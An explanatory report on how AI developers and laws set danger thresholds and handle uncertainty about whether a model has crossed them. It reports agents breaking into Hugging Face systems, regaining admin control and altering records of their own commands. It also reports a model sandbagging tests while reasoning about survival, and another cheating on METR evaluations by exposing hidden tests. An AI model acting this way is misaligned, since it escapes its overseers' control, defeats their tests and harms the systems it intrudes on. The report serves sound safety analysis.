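All four cases came from tests, and in three of them the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, and AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, but this doesn't support firm conclusions because, as Anthropic acknowledges, these were three isolated incidents in different settings.

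The tests may also understate the danger. Criminals can choose more harmful goals and run open-weight models without any developer's filters. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately and considers this a credible near-term threat. The known cases are also a minimum, because Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI announced one, and two of the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing.

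Recovery was possible each time because people still controlled the machines. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents reported the failure or waited for service to return, much as Carlsmith would expect of systems that do not seek power for its own sake. OpenAI had more trouble. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems and shut down the whole family of research models, and later paused some training.

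## How developers and laws define the danger threshold

In April 2025, fifteen months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI warned in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model good at both hacking and long independent work might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and that the company would then struggle to manage every other risk. The framework describes the levels of ability at which OpenAI will require stronger safeguards or stop. Other large developers publish similar documents. Their capability thresholds mostly name specific skills, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, and few mention human-level ability.

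### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which advanced AI would lead to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the abilities that the harm depends on.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
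5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

These criteria suit the view that one dangerous skill is enough, but they fit the access view much less well because testing a model cannot measure how many banks or power companies depend on it. They also fit slow harms badly, since a gradual loss of human influence might count as irremediable, but a developer could hardly test for it before release.

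Three categories currently qualify. In each, a model rated High would significantly increase an existing danger, and one rated Critical would create a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people when connected to the right equipment |
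| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

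The High level for biology turns the argument about the hardest step into a rule. It covers cases where a person with basic technical training supplies the goal and the labour, and the model supplies the missing expertise. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a developer cannot justify each new model by arguing that it adds little to the last one.

The Critical levels for biology and hacking describe systems that can do every step in one field. A system doesn't have to be good at anything else to reach them, and nobody has to have given it access. For example, a model can reach the Critical level for biology because someone could connect it to laboratory equipment, even if nobody has.

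Self-improvement is the category closest to the view that danger begins near human level, since OpenAI measures the model against its own staff. The company would recognise the Critical level by either a research agent better than any human scientist or an improvement as large as the one between its o1 and o3 models, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months. To make progress five times as fast, AI would have to do 80% of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, by the rough arithmetic that gives Anthropic at most a 1.35-fold speed-up. A system could do that and still be very bad at other work, such as running a shop.

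A model rated High needs strong protection against theft. If the rating is for biology or hacking, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. Only for hacking does OpenAI also require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when staff use it on a large scale. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the thresholds, especially the one for hacking, because so much depends on it. The post also complained that the document is a weak commitment because OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The July 2026 attack exposed another gap, since the agents were taking a test and the High rule on misbehaviour covered only large-scale internal use.

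OpenAI's 2025 rule for the Critical level is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none when it wrote the rule. This is the firmest commitment in the document, but the company can end a halt by writing the standard itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company first applied this level to Astra because of its hacking ability.

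### The promised rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which models operate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. A framework that took more account of a model's environment would move OpenAI towards the access view.

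OpenAI had not published a replacement by early December. On November 5, it still used the old scale to rate GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety evidence whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). If OpenAI adopted this fully, thresholds would matter less, because every such run would need a justification.

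### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level.

Google has three such levels for misuse. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The hacking level is similar. The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, is for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. All three concern a person misusing one of the model's skills, and Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI.

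Two further levels concern AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google can verify this more easily than a prediction, but only once the acceleration is under way. OpenAI tests for a research agent that is better than human scientists, which could in principle give an earlier warning.

To reach the "automation" level, a model must be able to take over all the work of any Google research team trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost. This is human parity in one occupation, with a cost condition like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The word "any" is ambiguous. If it means every team, a single team whose work is hard to automate would keep a model below the level, but a model would reach it much sooner if one team is enough.

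In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which can apply to less capable models. One covers weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities to find out useful facts about how people are running the model and to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. Bostrom's treacherous turn depends on the same abilities, but Google's level applies long before a system could defeat humanity. The agents that altered records of their own commands in July 2026 had at least a crude form of these abilities.

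Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt. It can proceed with a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level if it judges the model's security adequate and the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, Google requires itself to assess the remaining risk only before external release. For AI research capabilities, it must also do so before high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

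Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of these weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help expert teams make new kinds capable of far greater harm than past catastrophes. These thresholds resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and a model can likewise reach them through a single skill.

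Anthropic's research threshold covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, excellent research teams. The policy also covers sabotage by models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems, even if the models are only moderately good at acting independently and hiding what they do. The sabotage threshold reflects the access view more than the others do, because the same model could meet it at a company that gave it that access but not at one that kept it in a sandbox.

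### Where human level does appear

Developers compare models with people most directly when they consider loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, has three tiers for this risk.

| Tier | Ability compared with people | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but not at a level approaching expert humans | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
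| 2 | Broadly equivalent to an expert on complex, sustained tasks, though with strengths and weaknesses | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

The tiers allow for some uneven ability, but they assume that competence and stealth rise together. The Hugging Face attack shows the problem with this assumption. The agents probably would not have fitted Tier 2, because they wrote out their plans where people could read them and Sol's judgment was often poor. Yet for days they did things their developer had forbidden. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

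A newer proposal ties the danger threshold much more closely to general ability. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold would prioritize people's ability to monitor the model.

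OpenAI suggests measuring general ability partly by "perplexity", which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A language model predicts text one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. At 1 in 5, its perplexity would be 5, so lower is better. Companies could compare their models this way only if they used the same text and either divided it into pieces the same way or corrected for the difference.

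Perplexity might be a reasonable guide to broad ability, but it is a poor guide to any one skill. It is averaged over all the text, so an improvement doesn't show whether the model got better at poetry or at hacking. It also measures the model without the tools and software people add to it. A developer worried about a single dangerous skill would need separate tests, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

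### How much harm counts

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The laws use a much lower threshold. In its legal compliance document, OpenAI counts a risk if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

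That wording follows California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which also counts serious injuries. California's definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a serious crime if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, but amendments brought it close to California's definition.

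If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold for deaths and injuries is 40 times as high as California's, and its threshold for damage is at least 200 times as high. A cyberattack that cost $10 billion would be ten times over California's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would fall below both.

Yet the lower legal threshold has barely changed which abilities OpenAI looks for. The upper two tiers for biology in its legal document match the High and Critical levels almost word for word, and the top tier for hacking matches Critical. This might be reasonable for biology, since a model that could help a novice kill 50 people with a disease could probably help kill many more. It is less convincing for hacking, because a model might cross the legal threshold by enabling an attack on one hospital group or payments company, even if it couldn't break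 into many well-defended systems.

The "single incident" condition also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model to commit a million frauds costing $1,000 each, victims would lose $1 billion, but probably not in one incident. The accumulation of smaller disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes would probably fail the condition for the same reason. Both the laws and the company frameworks are designed mainly for sudden events.

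### Why laws count computation

Legislators have to decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. They have mostly used a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this and the European Commission can classify models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk too. California and New York apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

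Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, or 10^19 together:

10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Computation is useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two people who count it under the same rules should get roughly the same answer. Large amounts of it are also expensive, so the threshold spares universities and small companies from paperwork. Passing the threshold triggers legal duties, such as assessing risks and publishing a safety framework, whether or not a regulator has found the model dangerous.

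Training computation is still a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less of it. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in about three years and four months. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was written to cover. It would also cover more and more models that were not among the most advanced, because developers tend to use more computation every year.

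Training computation also leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous. A compute threshold would probably miss a narrow tool such as the drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules. A count of operations also would not reflect the software change that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, or the rewards that made the research model in the Hugging Face attack prone to probing other computers.

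OpenAI's legal document depends on the compute thresholds in the laws, while its Preparedness Framework does not. This separation seems sensible, provided that someone also looks for dangerous narrow models, which may never reach either threshold.

### Limits on risk itself

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, rather than a system's ability. In nuclear safety, for example, one scheme treats a risk of serious accident above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

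For 400 plants, the upper limit would allow an average of one serious accident every 25 years, and the lower limit one every 2,500 years. The limits do not depend on the type of reactor or its power, so a very powerful plant with better safeguards can meet them while a small plant with bad safeguards fails.

The same approach would be attractive for AI because it could account for ability, propensity and access together, all of which affect the probability of harm. It would also force a company to reveal how much danger it considers acceptable. Google will release a model only if it judges the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but its rules for that judgment don't specify a probability, so two executives could apply them in good faith and accept very different levels of risk.

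Developers rarely use such limits because they can't estimate the probabilities well. Consider a model that might help people make a weapon. An estimate could multiply the number of groups that want one, the chance that each tries in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help:

| | Groups | Chance of trying in a year | Chance of success | Expected attacks per year |
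|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| High estimate | 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to prove either set wrong. The low estimate gives one successful attack in 10,000 years, which is the nuclear industry's upper limit, while the high estimate gives one every two years. A proper calculation would also subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the model, and that number is uncertain too.

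Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and they can combine those rates to estimate the chance of an accident. AI developers have few serious incidents to learn from, and they replace their models every few months. AI models, unlike valves, can also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control for legal compliance, but its published tiers describe abilities and contain no probabilities.

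Rough estimates would still be useful, because they would reveal disagreements that a verdict of "acceptable" hides. If one expert's figure is 5,000 times another's, as in the example, the two can find out whether they disagree about the number of dangerous groups or about what the model can do.

### Grades for the frameworks, and the companies' defence

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

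Stelling and colleagues found three faults in nearly every framework. Companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for unknown risks. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is at least a partial exception on pausing. Searching for unknown risks may matter most, because developers can only set a threshold for a danger that someone has thought of. OpenAI foresaw in 2025 that a model might break out of a sandbox, but was still surprised when agents used a software service as a message board.

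The scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A company could ignore an excellent framework or behave more carefully than its framework requires. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. The scoring standard comes from industries that quantify risk, so companies that consider such numbers meaningless for AI were bound to lose marks.

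The companies have good reasons to describe thresholds in words. Benchmarks become obsolete quickly, so a threshold written as a score on a 2025 test might mean little in 2026. A score also depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's abilities, so a developer could stay below a number by trying less hard. A description such as "helps a novice create a known threat" stays relevant when the tests change, and it lets experts consider evidence that nobody planned for. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation.

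This defence is a stronger argument against relying on a single decisive score than against using numbers at all. The company that interprets the words also benefits from releasing the model. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires success against "many" well-defended systems, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that means five or fifty. Its High level for self-improvement is vaguer still, because it is largely a matter of opinion whether agents that often still need human help are equivalent to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer.

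OpenAI already decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, before making an overall judgment. Publishing the cutoff scores before testing a model would still leave room for judgment but make the cutoffs harder to change afterwards. The main drawback is that developers might start training models with those particular tests in mind.

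## What developers do when they cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models without knowing whether the models had crossed one of their thresholds. They usually assume that the model has crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards, which is fairly easy when those safeguards already exist. This approach became much harder in August 2026, when the threshold in doubt was one at which OpenAI had promised to stop development.

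### Why the answer is often unclear

Some thresholds are too vague for any test to show whether a system has crossed them. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that give novices meaningful help, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this might mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem in the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, the policy's research threshold referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first, which is probably much harder because computing power also limits progress.

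Tests also become too easy as models improve. Astra got everything right on ExploitBench, which shows only that its ability is at least that high. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that a model has already seen a test's answers in its training data. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws.

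Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Refusals can also make a model look less capable, as they did when GPT-5.2 Thinking refused 30% of the time on one set of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This can overestimate a model, but a criminal who found a way around the refusals would get whatever the model knew.

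Even good elicitation reveals only the capabilities that testers know how to elicit. The Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo saw this even in tests that gave the model no goal that would explain it.

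Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Both remedies require someone to notice the sandbagging first. In this case the consequences were limited because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so wrong answers could not have lowered its rating. The same behaviour could be much more serious in a model close to the Critical level.

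### What a few attempts can establish

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often give a model only a few attempts. Suppose that a model fails all ten of its attempts at a simulated attack. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails a test ten times in a row, evaluators using the usual 95% standard can conclude only that its success rate is below about 26%. A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could still fail all ten attempts.

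| Result | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 attempts | Up to about 26% |
| 0 successes in 100 attempts | Up to about 3% |
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | About 7% to 65% |
| 30 successes in 100 attempts | About 21% to 40% |

The first two rows give a 95% upper bound, and the last two give a 95% range. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on AISI's simulated network are therefore consistent with either a model that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds.

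A hundred failed attempts in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who could make 100 attempts unnoticed would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

These ranges account only for chance. They are valid only if the attempts are independent and the test resembles the real task. An attacker with better software around the model, or an easier target, might succeed far more often than the top of the range.

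The scoring rule also affects what a test result shows. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios under this rule. A pass is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. A failure is not conclusive either, because it is consistent with a success rate as high as 17% per attempt. The lenient rule still makes sense for a developer mainly worried about missing a dangerous ability.

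### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Running more attempts doesn't help when it is unclear what should count as a success. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol concealed code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

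METR could count the cheating attempts as failures, count them as successes or discard them.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the second range is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that gives someone's weight as 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots.

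An employer who wants work done properly would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking could reply that finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is the skill they fear. But stealing the answer to a long task doesn't show that a model could do the task, so the 270-hour figure is weak evidence of how long Sol could work productively. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

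METR still judged, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This reasoning is sensible but much weaker than a measurement, because a trend is least useful for recognising a model that departs from it, and some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. It says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

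METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and reported it. METR warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to avoid detection. This was plausible, since METR had seen Sol reason about the test environment. About two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had made no attempt on forbidden targets in tests where Sol often had. OpenAI credits better alignment training and may well be right, but a model that recognised the tests would have produced the same result.

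### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for a model if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. A developer that follows this rule needs good evidence of safety before it can leave out the stronger protections, and must apply them even without proof of danger.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's first release under the stronger protections, that of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold. The threshold resembled CB-1, Anthropic's current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear ones. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than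 its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the Level 3 protections anyway. These included classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, and over 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. The company had begun preparing the protections after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it thought its next models might need them. It reserved the right to remove them if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, did not come close enough to the threshold to cause concern, so the rule did not require the protections for it.

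OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, it treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Cybersecurity came next. In its documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, OpenAI judged the model below High in cybersecurity but expected other models to cross that threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

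OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the attack or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill and set a minimum score, which it calls a "canary" threshold. A model that misses any of these minimums is probably below OpenAI's High threshold, but one that reaches them all might be below it too, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders who could interrupt the model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three minimums.

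Irregular, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts to attack simulated networks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it did slightly worse than the older model at finding and exploiting flaws, scoring 72% against 75%. It also solved none of the challenges in a harder test, which required it to plan attacks in several stages and recover when something went wrong. OpenAI concluded that it could not be certain the model had reached its High threshold, but could not rule it out.

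OpenAI's public statements were less careful. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" on the same day OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, as it had already promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so the yes-or-no judgment that Anthropic could no longer make with confidence mattered much less.

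### Astra and the rule to halt

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

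OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began to monitor Astra wherever the model used tools. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

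OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and designated Astra as Critical on September 1. By then it had stronger evidence than benchmark scores. In tests led by human experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It had also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get access to the most advanced abilities at first.

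OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, although its rule for a Critical model requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Whether it broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply.

On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the rule applied only from September 1, when the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then it had safeguards in place that it considered sufficient, so it did not have to wait. Its framework separately requires additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach that level, and OpenAI did add some in August.

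This reading is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI did in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. If it had treated Astra as Critical for the same reason, it would have had to halt development on August 7. Instead, it responded to the uncertainty with extra safeguards and a partial pause. It also restarted its largest training run four days before it made the designation official.

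A practical argument for what OpenAI did is that someone has to run a model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards work, and the rule doesn't specify whether this counts as development. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs into the more secure environments. But the argument would justify an exception only for testing, and OpenAI also continued some smaller-scale training.

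Nobody outside OpenAI could compare Astra's safeguards with a standard set in advance. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it applied that level to Astra without having published the update. Its September 1 announcement describes safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without permission, but OpenAI was deciding which safeguards would be enough while it prepared the release.

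Astra is also an imperfect test of how OpenAI responds to a threshold, because the Hugging Face attack happened only weeks earlier. The company gives the attack as the reason for its two-week pause in training, which covered some of the work on Astra. It might have been less cautious with only the test results to go on. OpenAI says its caution still led to substantial costs and research delays, and it estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

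### When precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory explains why a developer might act without proof. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss that stronger safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of those safeguards. The developer should treat the threshold as crossed when

p × L > C

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold for hacking. If it has, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would create a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. Stronger safeguards would prevent nearly all of this and cost $50 million in computing, staff time and lost customers.

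0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million

The company should use the stronger safeguards, because $200 million is four times what they cost. It would break even if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold were 5%, so it can leave them out only if it is more than 95% sure that the model is below the threshold.

Now suppose that the stronger safeguards don't exist yet, and the only way to avoid the loss is a halt that costs $500 million. The break-even point is now 50%, so a 20% chance doesn't justify the halt. This is a reasonable argument for responding to the same uncertainty with cheap measures first and a halt only later, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra. Building safeguards early is also valuable, because a developer without them has to choose between an expensive halt and an unprotected release.

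A canary test can change the decision. Say that 95% of models above the threshold would pass the test, and so would 20% of models below it. The two possible results are then:

- Pass: 0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 54%
- Fail: 0.2 × 0.05 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5%

If the model fails the test, the probability that it has crossed the threshold falls below 5%, and the company can use its ordinary safeguards. If it passes, the probability is close to 50%, which is just high enough to justify the halt. A test like this is much better at showing that a model is below the threshold than at showing that it is above it, which is why GPT-5.3-Codex could pass all three of OpenAI's tests and still leave the company unsure whether the model was High.

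All these numbers are invented, and neither company gave similar ones for its decisions about Claude Opus 4 or Astra. The probability is the hardest to estimate, for the same reasons that the threshold was unclear. The rule is also of little use for existential catastrophe. If L is the loss of everything, even a tiny probability outweighs any cost, and nobody can reliably tell a tiny probability from zero.

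The rule also doesn't account for who bears the costs. The company would pay nearly all of the $50 million, while most of the $100 billion in damage would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss would be $20 million, less than the $50 million, so it would save money by leaving out safeguards that are clearly worthwhile for society. A developer acting in good faith could do the calculation correctly and still be under commercial pressure to ignore the result.

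### Safety margins

Developers can avoid some of these close calls by acting before a model reaches the threshold. A safety margin is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the threshold. It has to cover any ability the testers failed to bring out and any improvement before the next test.

AISI has estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 4.7 months. Between tests six months apart, it would rise by a factor of

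2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

If a threshold is set at attacks that would take a human expert 20 hours, a developer that tests every six months would have to act once a model could manage attacks of about 8.3 hours. Otherwise its systems might cross the threshold before the next test. If better elicitation could increase the length of attacks the model can manage by another 50%, the trigger should fall to about 5.5 hours. Testing every three months would reduce the allowance for progress between tests from a factor of about 2.4 to about 1.6, which would raise the trigger to nearly 13 hours before any allowance for elicitation.

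Developers test new models before release as well as at fixed intervals, so a long gap between tests matters most for models still in training or models that stay in use while people build better software around them.

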